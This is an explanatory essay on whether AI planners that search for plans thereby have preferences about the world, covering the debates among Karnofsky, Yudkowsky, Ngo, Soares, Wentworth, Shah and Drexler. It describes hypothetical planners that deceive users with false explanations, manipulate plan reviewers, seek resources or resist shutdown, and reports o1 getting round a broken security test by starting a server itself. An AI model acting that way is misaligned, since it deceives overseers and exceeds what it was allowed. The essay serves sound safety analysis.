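# Whether searching for plans that achieve outcomes implies preferences about the world

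## Plan search and three meanings of preference

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that takes a description of a desired outcome and returns a plan for reaching it. Examples include route finders, programs that schedule a factory's work, and programs that propose a series of reactions to make a particular molecule. Many planners use plan search, which means they generate candidate plans, predict the results, score them and keep the best. Writers on AI safety have disagreed since the early 2010s about what very capable plan search implies. Some argue that a system that can find plans for changing the world is already dangerous, even if all it does is output them. Others argue that finding a plan for a limited task is a computation that doesn't give the system preferences about how the world turns out.

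Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, hold the first view. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued for the second in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. If Drexler is right, people could use extremely capable planners as advisers and keep the decisions for themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's view implies that confining a system to advice removes much less of the danger than it seems to. The question is hard to settle partly because "preference" can mean several things, and a claim that holds for one meaning may fail for another.

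### How plan search works

The planner first generates candidate plans, which are sequences of actions that somebody could carry out. It then uses its world model to predict the result of each one. For a route finder, this model may be little more than a map with traffic estimates; a planner for business or medicine would also need some way to predict how people react. The planner then scores each predicted result by how well it meets the request, and returns the plan with the highest score. Real programs mix these steps together, since a prediction about a half-built plan often guides what the program generates next.

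The search is outcome-scored when a plan's score depends only on the outcome the world model predicts for it. As a formula:

```
best plan = argmax over p in P of  Σ_o  M(o | p) × S(o)
```

P is the set of candidate plans. M(o | p) is the probability that the world model gives to outcome o if someone carries out plan p, and S(o) is the score that the request assigns to that outcome. The sum over all outcomes is the plan's expected score, and "argmax" picks the plan with the largest sum. Because p appears only inside M, two plans with the same predicted outcomes tie, even if their actions differ. Whether a plan is lawful, polite or easy to follow affects its rank only if those facts are part of the outcome and affect its score.

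The set P matters as much as the score, because no practical planner examines every possible plan. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2012 that even a route finder would probably use a shortcut such as weighted A*, which extends the most promising partial routes first and returns a route that is worse than the best by at most a known factor. Nobody can guarantee even that for open-ended problems. The resulting plan therefore depends on both the score and which plans the generator readily proposes.

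Participants in this debate call the whole procedure consequentialist reasoning, meaning choosing actions or plans by their predicted consequences. Here the term refers to a kind of cognition, not the moral theory. Someone who believes that lying is always wrong still reasons this way when she chooses a bus by where it will take her.

### Supplies to a clinic by noon

Suppose someone asks a planner to get medical supplies to a clinic by noon, and its generator proposes three plans. The world model predicts that the delivery will succeed with probability 0.80 if the truck takes the main road, 0.90 if it goes by the bridge, and 0.99 if it takes the main road and the authorities close that road to all other traffic until the truck has passed.

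Let S be 1 if the supplies arrive by noon and 0 if they do not. The expected score of each plan is then just its probability of success, and the search returns the closure. The world model may predict quite accurately that closing the road will hold up an ambulance and strand commuters. With a score that counts only arrival, those predictions change nothing. Suppose instead that the request deducts 0.10 for closing a public road:

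| Plan | Expected score, arrival only | Expected score, with 0.10 deducted for a closure |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Main road closed to other traffic | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Now the bridge scores highest. Any deduction smaller than 0.09, the original gap between the two best plans, would have left the closure on top. With a less inventive generator that never proposed closing the road, the bridge would have won under either score, so in this case the troublesome plan was considered only because the generator was more capable.

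A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In decision theory, an ideal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. S serves as the utility function within this one search, but this doesn't imply that the planner as a whole has a utility function that accounts for everything it does across all requests.

An episode is one run of the planner on one task, from request to output. Nothing the planner does afterwards counts towards that task's score. In the clinic case, the episode ends when the planner returns a route, before the truck leaves the depot. Drexler describes a natural arrangement of this kind, in which developers apply a fixed system without memory to one problem after another, so each answer is a single step taken without information from earlier ones.

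A bounded task is limited in scope, duration and resources. An example is making one delivery to a clinic this morning with the trucks at hand, as opposed to keeping the clinic supplied forever. These limits apply to what the planner has to achieve and do not by themselves limit how a plan affects other people. Closing the road to make the delivery would still affect everyone who wanted to drive on it.

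Instrumental subgoals are subgoals that are useful for many different goals. Drexler lists five that the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses: self-preservation, keeping one's goals intact, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Control of a road is a small example of gaining resources. It would help a mail van or an evacuation as readily as a medical delivery, so it can appear in a high-scoring plan even though nobody asked for it. In the clinic case, however, whoever carries out the plan would gain this control, and the planner would gain nothing from it.

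### What "preference" can mean

In the weakest sense, a preference is a score used inside one search. The planner "prefers" the closure to the bridge in that the closure scores 0.99, the bridge scores 0.90, and the selection step keeps the higher score. Chess programs prefer some moves to others in the same way.

In a second sense, "preference" means a tendency to steer the actual world towards a result despite obstacles. For example, a dispatch system might send out a supply truck, track it by satellite, detect that a bridge has flooded and redirect the driver. An observer could detect this tendency without looking inside the system, by putting obstacles in the truck's way and watching whether the supplies still arrived. While the tendency lasts, the system appears to have a preference over world states, meaning a ranking of ways the actual world could be that guides what it does.

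A lasting preference is more demanding, because it must be a preference over world states that stays the same across episodes and requests. A system with a lasting preference for well-supplied clinics would still have it the next day, when someone asked for help with a parade route, and might bias its advice to keep roads clear for clinic deliveries.

A system can have a preference in one of these senses and lack it in another. A thermostat steers a room towards 20 degrees, even with open windows or on cold nights, without searching through plans. The dispatch system steers towards one destination for a morning, but if its operators wipe its memory and give it a different destination after lunch, it may keep nothing of the morning's aim. A chess program can rank millions of positions and not respond when someone unplugs it.

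The clinic example establishes only that the planner has a search score. Suppose the dispatcher finds the plan to close the road absurd and throws it away. The program, as described, has already finished, so it won't react even if the supplies sit in the depot all day. A planner that was steering might, for example, submit the same plan again under another description, or word its first report to frighten the dispatcher off the bridge. Evidence of a lasting preference would have to come from other requests. If someone asks the next morning for the delivery that disturbs traffic least, a planner that simply follows its four steps will rank the closure last, whatever its ranking the day before.

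The example does not rule out steering or lasting preferences in other systems that return good plans. Programmers who write the four steps by hand know roughly what the program contains, but developers who train a neural network select it for the quality of its output and do not write its steps. A network that reliably returns the best route might do so by a search like the one above, or by some process with further aims of its own, and the formula would describe its answers on the clinic task equally well in both cases. A planner can also cause harm without having a preference in either of the stronger senses, since the ambulance will be late if the dispatcher follows its advice and closes the road.

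### Tool AI and the exchange of 2012

The dispute took its present shape when Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend the Singularity Institute in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). Among his objections was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent, a system that acts to maximize something, and had neglected the alternative of a "tool".

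Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one for the user to follow or ignore. He compared two programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given a fixed set of data. The agent's next step is to execute that action. The tool's next step is to summarize the calculation for the user, including the recommended action, the likely intermediate outcomes, and other actions that also scored well. Since neither step of the tool program is to maximize anything in the world, he called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something, and saw no reason to expect it to deceive its users. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first. If it needed more data, it could report that and leave the collecting to people.

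Karnofsky had developed the idea the year before in a conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. GiveWell (2011) published the transcript, in which Karnofsky sketched the program as code. It builds a utility function from the user's request, loops through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, keeps whichever has the highest utility so far, and ends by reporting the winner. This closely matches outcome-scored search. The tool would become an agent if the last line executed the winning action instead of reporting it.

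This proposal resembles an older one, the oracle, which is an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to Bostrom. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examines ways to control an oracle and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. Karnofsky insisted that a tool was different. As he read the literature, an oracle was either a system with its own goals that people had confined, or one carefully designed to want to be helpful, whereas a tool had no goals.

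Alignment Forum's *Oracle AI* reports an argument against that distinction. The argument is that any system giving correct answers must somehow pick the few correct beliefs out of the many incorrect ones, which makes it an optimization process with the goal of selecting correct beliefs. This is sound if "goal" means only a score inside a search, but it gives no reason to think that the system would steer the world towards anything.

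Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky the same year with an argument that did not depend on the tool wanting anything. It concerned the seemingly harmless step of reporting plans to users. A very capable planner's reasons may be too complex for its users to understand. For example, a chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. So somebody must write a program that selects an explanation. According to Yudkowsky, that program has to model the user, predict what the user will believe after reading each possible explanation, and choose among explanations on that basis. This is a second search, and its outcomes are the user's beliefs. If developers score explanations by whether things turn out well, a false explanation that leads the user to do the right thing can score higher than a true one. In the clinic case, a report that exaggerates the danger of the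 bridge might be the surest way to get the road closed.

The objection is strong against an explainer that developers score by results. It is weaker against a planner that prints its top candidates with their probabilities and stops, which is closer to what Karnofsky had described, though such a printout may be of little use when the plans are too complicated for people to check. Karnofsky also thought that practically every existing program could run as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that computers reallocate memory, and cars adjust their fuel mix, without asking anyone's permission. His reply concerns what people are likely to build and doesn't settle whether the search in a planner already contains the danger.

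The later literature gives two opposed answers to that question. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the reasoning that finds effective plans for hard problems is consequentialist, and therefore dangerous whatever form its output takes. Drexler claims that a system at any level of intelligence can optimize within a bounded task without having preferences about the state of the world.

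## The case that finding plans is already dangerous reasoning

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about this with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, over several sessions on a chat server, while Soares moderated. Ngo thought that an AI trained only to solve intellectual problems, such as proving theorems, might far surpass humans at them without acquiring goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI affects the world, and that writing "intellectual problems" in the code's comments doesn't change those effects.

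Yudkowsky's argument concerns plans that are too hard for people to find themselves. He expects that, at best, a few groups will have world-destroying AI to themselves for between three months and two years, after which too many others will have it for the world to survive. He therefore asks what those first groups could do with their AI to prevent that. His stock example, which he says he wouldn't actually choose, is to build self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip used to train AI. He agreed with Ngo that weaker systems can beat people at many tasks without being able to take over anything, and he did not rule out that a program with a vast memory for shallow proof patterns could safely prove one famous conjecture.

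### Three premises

Yudkowsky didn't lay the argument out in steps, but what he told Ngo amounts to three premises:

1. Hard outcomes need a search over consequences. Reality is complicated, so even a simply stated result can require complicated actions, and something has to work out which actions would lead to it.
2. Such a search finds instrumental subgoals because they work. Plans that gain resources or avoid interference are more likely to succeed, so they score well.
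3. Calling the output a mere plan changes neither of these facts. The plan still describes actions that would produce the outcome, and people want it because they intend to carry it out.

Yudkowsky supported the claim about search by asking why a book of regulations is so much clumsier than a hunter-gatherer. Managers who don't trust their staff to pursue a goal have to work out in advance what the staff should do in each situation. Their book of regulations would need an unmanageable number of entries of the form "if you observe this, do that" to match somebody who looks around and thinks.

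Yudkowsky uses "search" broadly, however. When a cat misses a mouse, small changes follow all over its brain, and in time many parts that run no search of their own come to help it catch mice. Yudkowsky counts the whole cat as a rudimentary consequentialist. Later in their conversation, Ngo pointed out that people often don't see their concepts, such as the instinct not to kill, as ways of reaching a goal. Yudkowsky replied that humans still have a consequentialist structure but don't fully understand it. If the term covers all of this, it's hard to think of a competent creature it would exclude, which makes the premise safer but less informative.

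On instrumental subgoals, he reasons that a strong search will find any strategy that a human observer can spot. If people can see that some step would yield a certain number of paperclips, they should expect a superintelligence that maximizes paperclips to take that step or a better one. To stop his readers from imagining human reluctance or blind spots, he suggested replacing the superintelligence with a broken time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no beliefs or desires, but its output will mislead the people next to it if that is part of the surest route to more paperclips.

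Ngo then proposed a system that only writes down its plans for people to read. Yudkowsky asked what criterion it would use to select those plans. If the task is to design nanomachines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between a system that sends DNA sequences directly to a laboratory and one whose users read the sequences and retype them into an email. This argument is convincing when the users only relay the plan, but much less so for the dispatcher in the clinic example, who can see at a glance that closing the road is absurd. The premise about labels therefore depends on the plans being too complicated for people to check.

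Ngo's best attempt to separate finding plans from pursuing goals was a planner for hypothetical situations. Its users describe a situation they are not in, and it returns a plan that would reach the goal there. In his view, such a system does consequentialist reasoning without being a consequentialist, because it doesn't choose its outputs to achieve its own goals. Yudkowsky accepted that this design was coherent and would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous". He doubted that training on hypothetical problems would reliably produce a system that cared only about them. He also thought an output that would kill the operators in the imagined situation might kill the real ones too. If somebody describes the actual world as the next hypothetical, the planner becomes the dangerous system without any internal change.

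Soares suggested that readers would still see a difference between describing a plan and executing it. Yudkowsky agreed that there is one, but said that a single line of code outside the planner would remove it. That is true, though people would have to add the line. His separate doubt about training concerns what sort of system the planner is, and none of the three premises supports it.

### Yudkowsky's corrections to a summary

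In November 2021, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, circulated a draft summary of the debate for the *Alignment Newsletter*, and he and Yudkowsky discussed its wording by email. Yudkowsky asked Shah not to call this his "main argument", because he had been responding to Ngo's questions and would have emphasized other points with someone else. Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain the goals that plans aim for. Yudkowsky thought this excluded a large share of possible solutions, and preferred to say only that people should expect a catastrophe by default.

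Yudkowsky also corrected a passage in Shah's draft that bears on whether planners have preferences. In it, Yudkowsky granted that a system that states plans without executing them might be a small improvement. The passage placed the remaining risk in the plan and in the misaligned optimization that produced it, "even if there was no 'agent' that specifically wanted the goal". Yudkowsky replied that he saw no significant improvement if the plans are meant to be powerful enough for humans to save the world with them. If the plans are too weak for that, he considered the AI safe but useless. He also found the remark about there being no agent confused, and said he would never restate his opinion that way. If someone were stuck on the word "agent", he would try to talk without using it.

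In these exchanges, Yudkowsky avoids saying whether every planner has preferences about the world, or whether a planner could be dangerous without them. He told Ngo that the danger lies in the structure of planning, though people look for it in some inner property of caring about reality. Drexler's claim is about preferences, so the two disagree less directly than their tone suggests.

Shah agreed that plans with a large impact require consequentialist reasoning, and that this reasoning is frightening, but only to the extent that it is aimed at a bad goal. He also thought that a plan people carry out themselves could cause extinction only if it was complicated enough that they didn't realize where it led. He saw a fair chance that this would keep such systems safe until they were intelligent enough to be used to end the danger.

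Ngo made a more basic complaint in the public comments that precede Shah and Yudkowsky's emails. He was not sure that "consequentialism", as Yudkowsky used it, was defined well enough to predict anything, and asked for advance predictions that would distinguish it from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky answered that this was like asking Newton to prove the worth of calculus by using it to produce some valuable object. He thought Ngo should ask how people know that real systems end up close to the abstraction. That is a fair question, but Yudkowsky has to answer it, and he said repeatedly that he didn't know how to convey what he saw.

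### The argument from the space of plans

One version of the argument involves no planner. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a blog post in the form of a dialogue, paraphrases a conversation with John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. The argument considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most of the plans do nothing useful. According to Wentworth, most of those that do work involve acquiring resources and starting some consequentialist process, and most of these acquire the resources in a way hostile to human values. His reason is that consequentialism takes few bits to specify (a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice), while human values take a great many.

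If this is right, someone who asks an oracle for a hundred plans shouldn't expect half of them to be reasonable. She could try to throw out the hostile ones, but she would have to recognize them, and she might read for a very long time before finding a good one.

"Most plans" means little until somebody says how the plans are sampled. Let W be the set of plans that work, H the set that acquire power in harmful ways, and G(p) the probability that the generator proposes plan p. The chance that a working plan is harmful is then:

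```
Pr(harmful | works) = Σ_{p in W and H} G(p)  /  Σ_{p in W} G(p)
```

Wentworth bases his argument on how many plans of each kind exist and how briefly they can be specified. He assumes that a real generator's G roughly follows these quantities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 plans work and 990 of them are harmful. If the generator is equally likely to propose each, a working plan has a 0.99 probability of being harmful. Now suppose that developers trained the generator on records of human projects, and it is 1,000 times as likely to propose each of the ten harmless plans as each harmful one, because the harmless plans resemble what people already do. The probability falls to about 0.09 for the same list of plans.

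This defence gets weaker as the goal gets harder. If no ordinary project would cure cancer, W no longer contains the familiar, harmless plans, and the generator has no examples to imitate. A planner that returns the highest-scoring plan can also return a harmful one even when harmful plans are rare. Only one of the three clinic plans involved closing a road, and the search returned it because the closure slightly raised the chance of success.

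The step about human values is also open to doubt. A plan can be acceptable to people without encoding everything they value. A well-run drug trial, for example, leaves nearly everyone alone, and its protocol contains no theory of what they care about. Whether plans this modest can achieve a given hard goal depends on the goal, and can't be determined from the number of bits in human values alone.

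Ngo replied to the post by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, ranging from beating a grandmaster at chess, through solving the Riemann hypothesis and founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, but it plainly fails for chess. Commenters answered that developers can restrict a chess program to legal moves, whereas a planner that knew about the wider world might suggest drugging the opponent. This explains why chess is safe, but not where the danger begins. Soares had raised the same uncertainty while moderating Ngo and Yudkowsky, suggesting that a key disagreement was whether reasoning that isn't yet frightening could end the period of acute risk.

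Two other commenters disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One calculated that picking out a good plan takes about 7 bits of selection if one in a hundred is good, and about 33 bits if only one in ten billion is. The difference seemed manageable to this commenter, since people can train a model to imitate their judgements and then search for plans that the model rates highly. The other replied that if one plan in a hundred million is good and each takes ten hours to evaluate, a person would need some 100,000 years to find a single example to approve. The first commenter pointed out that people can also learn from bad plans by ranking them, and guessed that the real requirement was between 1,000 and 100,000 bits. The more serious objection was that a planner may produce bad plans for a systematic reason, in which case picking the best of them may never lead to a good one.

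### Long tasks and the dilemma for oracles

Soares made the connection to wanting explicit in 2023. The AI systems of the time were poor at long tasks, such as novel large-scale engineering projects, and didn't seem to want much, and he claimed that these were "more-or-less the same fact". A long task in a large and surprising world involves obstacles that nobody foresaw. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would rarely finish, so a system that succeeds has probably become good at removing obstacles and returning to its original target. By "wanting" he meant only this outward behaviour, which is close to steering as described in the previous section.

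He added that the target need not be the one developers trained for, though he admitted he had even less argument for this. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but they came to want other things, such as good food and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control. If an AI acquired an unintended target in a similar way, people trying to shut it down would be an obstacle to reaching that target. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that a system good at working out how to get one thing might pursue something else as soon as someone asked it to.

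Soares argued in a comment on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* that for many tasks, a complete plan is too big to write down. This weakens the case for treating an oracle as an exception on the grounds that it can hand over a complete plan and never need to correct course. If a research project involves twelve experiments in a row and each can turn out in ten ways, the plan needs a trillion branches. The planner would also have to work out what every result means for the next step, including all the results that never occur. Even in chess, the possibilities multiply too fast. A commenter on the same post followed common replies through six moves of one opening and found that only about 20% of games would follow that line.

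Faced with such a task, Soares argued, an oracle can give only a few kinds of answer:

- It may report that it found no plan, or that it ran out of time or memory. Its users then have nothing.
- It may return a plan that involves running a reasoner, meaning a system that interprets events as they happen and decides what to do next. The users then have to make sure that the reasoner is safe.
- It may ask for live observations and return one small action at a time, which by default nobody can interpret. The users then have to make sure that the oracle itself is safe, and calling it an oracle only reassures them.

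Soares wasn't sure that curing cancer needs a reasoner, since an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough. Later in the thread, he also agreed that people can shorten some plans without putting a full reasoner into them. But he said he knew of no task both easy enough to escape the dilemma and large enough to make the world safe.

The weak point in the argument is the oracle that requests live observations. One reader of Soares's 2023 argument asked why people can't just ask again at every step. Suppose a flood lasts all day and a clinic needs several deliveries. At six in the morning the dispatcher gives the planner the latest road reports, and it returns a route and stops. At nine she starts a fresh episode with new reports. The planner has no record of the first run except what she types in, yet together they can get around a washed-out bridge that neither expected. The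 combined system keeps returning to the same target, so by Soares's definition it wants the clinic supplied, but it does this because the dispatcher keeps asking.

Using fresh episodes answers the claim that long tasks require a planner with a lasting aim, but it doesn't make the advice safe. If every episode scores actions by the same predicted long-run outcome, the dispatcher will receive the same actions that a single agent would have chosen by replanning at six and at nine. If she can't judge them, she may follow a harmful plan one innocent-looking step at a time. With fresh episodes, though, she can change the request or stop asking, and no process is still running that could resist the change. It's also unclear how much performance people would lose by working this way, and the reader who proposed it left that open.

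Yudkowsky and Soares restated their view for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), emphasizing training. Developers reward an AI for succeeding at tasks, and training strengthens whatever internal processes led to success. Persistence and working around obstacles often lead to success, so training tends to produce an AI that behaves as if it wants things. One of the book's examples is OpenAI's o1 model, released in 2024. In a security test, o1 had to obtain a secret from a server that the testers had failed to start. It found another way into the test system and started the server itself, with an instruction to output the secret. This is good evidence that a trained system can pursue a target persistently within one task. But o1 had tools and acted on a live system, so the example is less informative about an AI that only returns plans. It also doesn't show that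 o1's aim lasted beyond the test.

### From a dangerous plan to a dangerous planner

If all three premises are true and Wentworth is right about how plans are distributed, people who carry out a plan for a hard goal will probably do great harm. But we can't yet conclude from this whether the planner ranks ways the actual world could be. Yudkowsky's time machine produces lethal outputs without having a mind. Someone who drew a working plan at random from Wentworth's list would probably also get a dangerous one, even though a list has no preferences about how its plans are used.

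To move from claims about the plan to claims about the planner, the argument must also assume that when developers select a system for finding good plans for hard goals, they get one that also applies its search to its own situation and chooses its outputs for their effects on the actual world. Yudkowsky believes something like this. He compared the problem to building an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones. Such an AI is possible in principle, but the first red-car driver that training finds will probably be able to drive blue cars too. He also noted that evolution selected humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities were general enough to build nuclear power plants.

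Both examples are about abilities. Yudkowsky said that the red-car driver would be close to driving a blue car if something pointed it at one, but the argument still needs an account of what that something would be. Soares's account of long tasks suggests one possibility, which is that training on tasks full of obstacles might reward a system for holding on to a target of its own. That would be less likely if developers trained the system only on short, separate episodes. Ngo answered that humans seek power largely because they evolved in conditions that rewarded it, and that an AI trained to answer questions would lack much of the same machinery. He pointed to GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that could do some reasoning while showing little agency. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had memorized shallow patterns and was weak evidence about systems that could find superhuman plans, and neither of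 them had such a system to examine.

Whether a planner has preferences about the world affects what people can do about the danger. If it has none, its users can ask for ten plans, show them to rival experts and discard them all, and it won't resist. If it does have preferences, it has reason to choose plans that will get past their review. Ngo asked whether training could at least produce a system that spent 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a system designing nanomachines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators. He is surely right, but the example assumes a planner already working against its operators, which is what the further premise was supposed to establish.

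Human review of plans can also fail when the planner has no preferences beyond its search score. If the request scores plans by what happens after people read them, a misleading plan can score highest for the same reason as the false explanations in Yudkowsky's reply to Karnofsky.

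## The case that a bounded task involves no preferences about the world

Drexler agrees that a powerful search can return a harmful plan, but he denies that the system running it must therefore have aims of its own in the world. In his 2019 report, he describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of further AI systems, which people combine as they need them. In a 2018 talk, he described a service as something that somebody wants done "in bounded time with bounded resources". He expects that services will eventually perform nearly every human task at a superintelligent level, without anyone having to build one agent that does them all.

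Drexler's view is usually summarized as the claim that a system can optimize within a bounded task without having preferences about the world. This is a paraphrase, and three passages in his report come closest to it. In section 19.4, he writes that Google's neural translation system "has no goal beyond translating a given sentence", and that applying more intelligence to the job would not widen the goal. In section 26.6, he notes that no component of his proposed design system has the task of optimizing its own structure or "a utility function over states of the world". In section 27.5, he writes that drawing up options for a human decision-maker does not require a system to have such a utility function.

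All three passages are narrower than the summary. Section 19.4 is about one existing program. Section 26.6 is about the tasks people give components, and a component could acquire some other aim while learning its task. Section 27.5 is about the form of the advice, for which Drexler recommends Pareto criteria. Under these, an adviser drops an option only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the clinic case, if only reliability and disruption count, the planner would drop the main road, because the bridge is more reliable and disrupts nobody. It would report both the bridge and the closure, and the dispatcher would decide how much disruption a more reliable delivery is worth. The planner doesn't need a number for that trade-off, but it does need a definition of disruption.

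### Goals that end with the task

Drexler starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. Writers on AI risk usually cite the thesis to warn that a superintelligence might pursue something worthless, such as making paperclips. In section 19.2, Drexler points out that the thesis also allows for a superintelligent system whose goal is to finish a small job by a deadline.

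The next step concerns instrumental subgoals. Bostrom argued that these are useful for a wide range of final goals, and Drexler replies in section 19.4 that a wide range is still a limited one. Bostrom's discussion supposes that an agent's final goals concern the future. Staying in operation, for example, is useful only to a system that still has something to do. We can write the point as a sum:

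```
net value of a subgoal = Σ_{t ≤ T} b(t) − c
```

Here T is when the task ends, b(t) is what the subgoal contributes to the task at time t, and c is how much pursuing the subgoal detracts from the task while it is running. Contributions after T don't count. Suppose a translator has ten seconds for a sentence and could obtain a thousand extra processors in an hour. The processors would arrive too late to help, and the effort of getting them would slow the translation down. A system that habitually sought such resources would do worse at its job, so developers who select for performance would tend to remove the habit. Drexler adds that the same pressure can remove unrelated planning and modelling, as well as wasteful actions.

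A deadline excludes only the subgoals that would help too late. Closing the road to the clinic would help before noon, so a noon deadline gives the planner no reason to avoid closing it.

The orthogonality thesis also shows only that bounded goals are possible. Drexler argues in section 19.6 that they would be normal, because practical work already comes in bounded pieces. Providing a service, developing the system that provides it, consulting users, checking quality and installing upgrades are separate tasks, and each has to finish without undue cost or delay. He finds it hard to think of a human goal that people could serve better in another way, except the explicit goal of optimizing the whole world.

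### Minsky's chess machine and the cost of resources

In section 19.3, Drexler recalls a difficulty that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, raised in conversation around 1990. A goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess can have an enormous subgoal, such as converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The phrase "best possible" puts no limit on time or materials. A machine that takes a month to build is useless to a player with five minutes on the clock, but it might be ready well before the end of a correspondence game that lasts for years.

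Drexler therefore needs limits on resources as well as time, and he supplies them in section 8 by counting costs against the score. In symbols:

```
score = value of the result − λ × resources used − μ × side effects
```

The developers choose the weights λ and μ. If both are zero, a stronger search is better at finding extravagant plans. With a suitable λ, the penalty for building Minsky's factory outweighs the gain from slightly better chess, and a stronger search is better at finding ways to play well with few resources. Drexler argues in section 8.4 that when the objective is bounded, distant and long-term effects add nothing to the score, so the system has no reason to bring them about. If side effects are also penalized, stronger optimization will reduce them.

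Drexler applies the same reasoning to the design of the system itself. Engineers who optimize for one job give up abilities that serve another, which is why a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record. Section 8.5 extends this to thinking. If developers penalize a system for using information, model capacity and planning, it may never come up with a perverse plan, because that would take knowledge or computation they left out to reduce the penalty. He notes that the penalty need not match the real price of computing, so developers can set it to shape the system.

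Some invented numbers show how this would work. Suppose developers are choosing between two planners for the clinic's deliveries. One models only roads. The other also models the officials who could close them, and needs five times as much computation:

| Planner | Chance of success | Units of computation | Score at 0.01 per unit | Score at 0.03 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads only | 0.90 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
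| Roads and officials | 0.99 | 5 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

At any charge above 0.0225 per unit, the developers will choose the planner that can't work out how to get a road closed. They will also lose whatever else the rejected planner could have done with its knowledge of officials, such as getting permission to land a helicopter during a flood. This may be a good trade-off for ordinary deliveries. But Yudkowsky's argument is about plans that people badly need and can't find for themselves, and a charge high enough to exclude dangerous planning might exclude those plans too.

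The cost terms also have to be right. Processor time and electricity are easy to meter, so Drexler has a fairly good answer to Minsky. Side effects are much harder to account for, because an effect nobody thought to list has a weight of zero. If the developers count delays to cars but forget trains, a stronger search has a better chance of finding a plan that blocks the railway. Drexler answers that developers can train models to predict what people would disapprove of, instead of writing the list by hand. This approach depends on how accurate those predictions are for plans unlike any that people have judged before.

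### Translation with broad knowledge

Drexler doesn't want to rely on ignorance alone, so in Section 21 he argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still perform a bounded task safely. His main example is machine translation. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) illustrates this with a superintelligent Google Translate that would work faster and better than any human translator and capture subtleties beyond a native speaker. It would have to know about chemistry, sport, history and human motives, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of text and returns another.

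The translation systems of the time already suggested this combination. Google trained one on tens of millions of sentence pairs. With little modification, the same architecture learned to handle twelve language pairs using 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), no more than the single-pair version used. Researchers found that the multilingual systems had similar internal encodings for sentences with the same meaning, whatever language they came from. Drexler infers that the systems had learned to represent meaning largely independently of language. Nobody had specified the task formally, because the training data and the measure of success defined it implicitly.

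Translation is good evidence that knowledge and skill don't produce aims by themselves, but it is weak evidence about planners. Developers can train a translator by comparing its output with a human translation, without considering what happens after somebody reads it. The translator doesn't need to search over consequences, so the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply. In section 21.8, Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation, and he warns that the same broad understanding could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraint.

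Later systems have undermined one of Drexler's expectations. In section 8.3, he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, and that an efficient path planner would never translate. Large language models can attempt both, because developers found it worthwhile to train one broad model for many jobs. In an online discussion, *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, one participant concluded that Yudkowsky so far looked right, and Drexler wrong, about a single monolithic agent. The same participant also noted that the copies of ChatGPT are identical and do not persist independently. Broad ability does not imply a lasting preference, so the objection does not refute Drexler's claim about goals. But breadth does remove a safeguard, since a broad model may know enough to devise a perverse plan even when its task is small.

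### A system that designs things

Drexler's discussion of engineering design in section 26 is more relevant, because design is a planning task. It connects means to ends, and a good design system would model the outside world, formulate plans and talk to people. Drexler acknowledges that this closely matches the standard description of a dangerous AI. He then divides the work into parts. Suppose a town wants a footbridge over a river that floods:

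1. A conversational interface asks what the town wants, and turns the answers, sketches and references to other bridges into an informal description.
2. Another component turns the description into technical specifications, such as the span, the load and the clearance above flood level. The town can revise these as it learns more.
3. The core of the system generates candidate bridges, simulates how each would perform, and scores the results against the objectives and constraints. It repeats this many times. The constraints include general ones that nobody in the town thought to mention.
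4. A shared library stores useful new designs for later projects.
5. People, with help from AI systems, screen the finished designs and compare them with competing ones. If the town builds a bridge, experience with it informs future designs.

Another set of AI systems develops and upgrades the design system. Drexler expects real systems to divide the work even more finely, because designing a circuit requires different methods from designing an aircraft frame.

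The third step is nearly the kind of plan search that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist. So Drexler accepts that useful planners will search over consequences, but he rejects the inference that they therefore have goals in the world. The core's task ends when it returns its candidates, and the town can then build one of them or spend the money on a ferry.

In section 26.6, he explains why the components should stay on task. Developers select the basic AI tools for performance, the systems that build AI systems for the quality of what they build, and the design components for good designs. At every level, activity that doesn't help with the task wastes resources, so selection works against it. Stronger optimization should increase this pressure.

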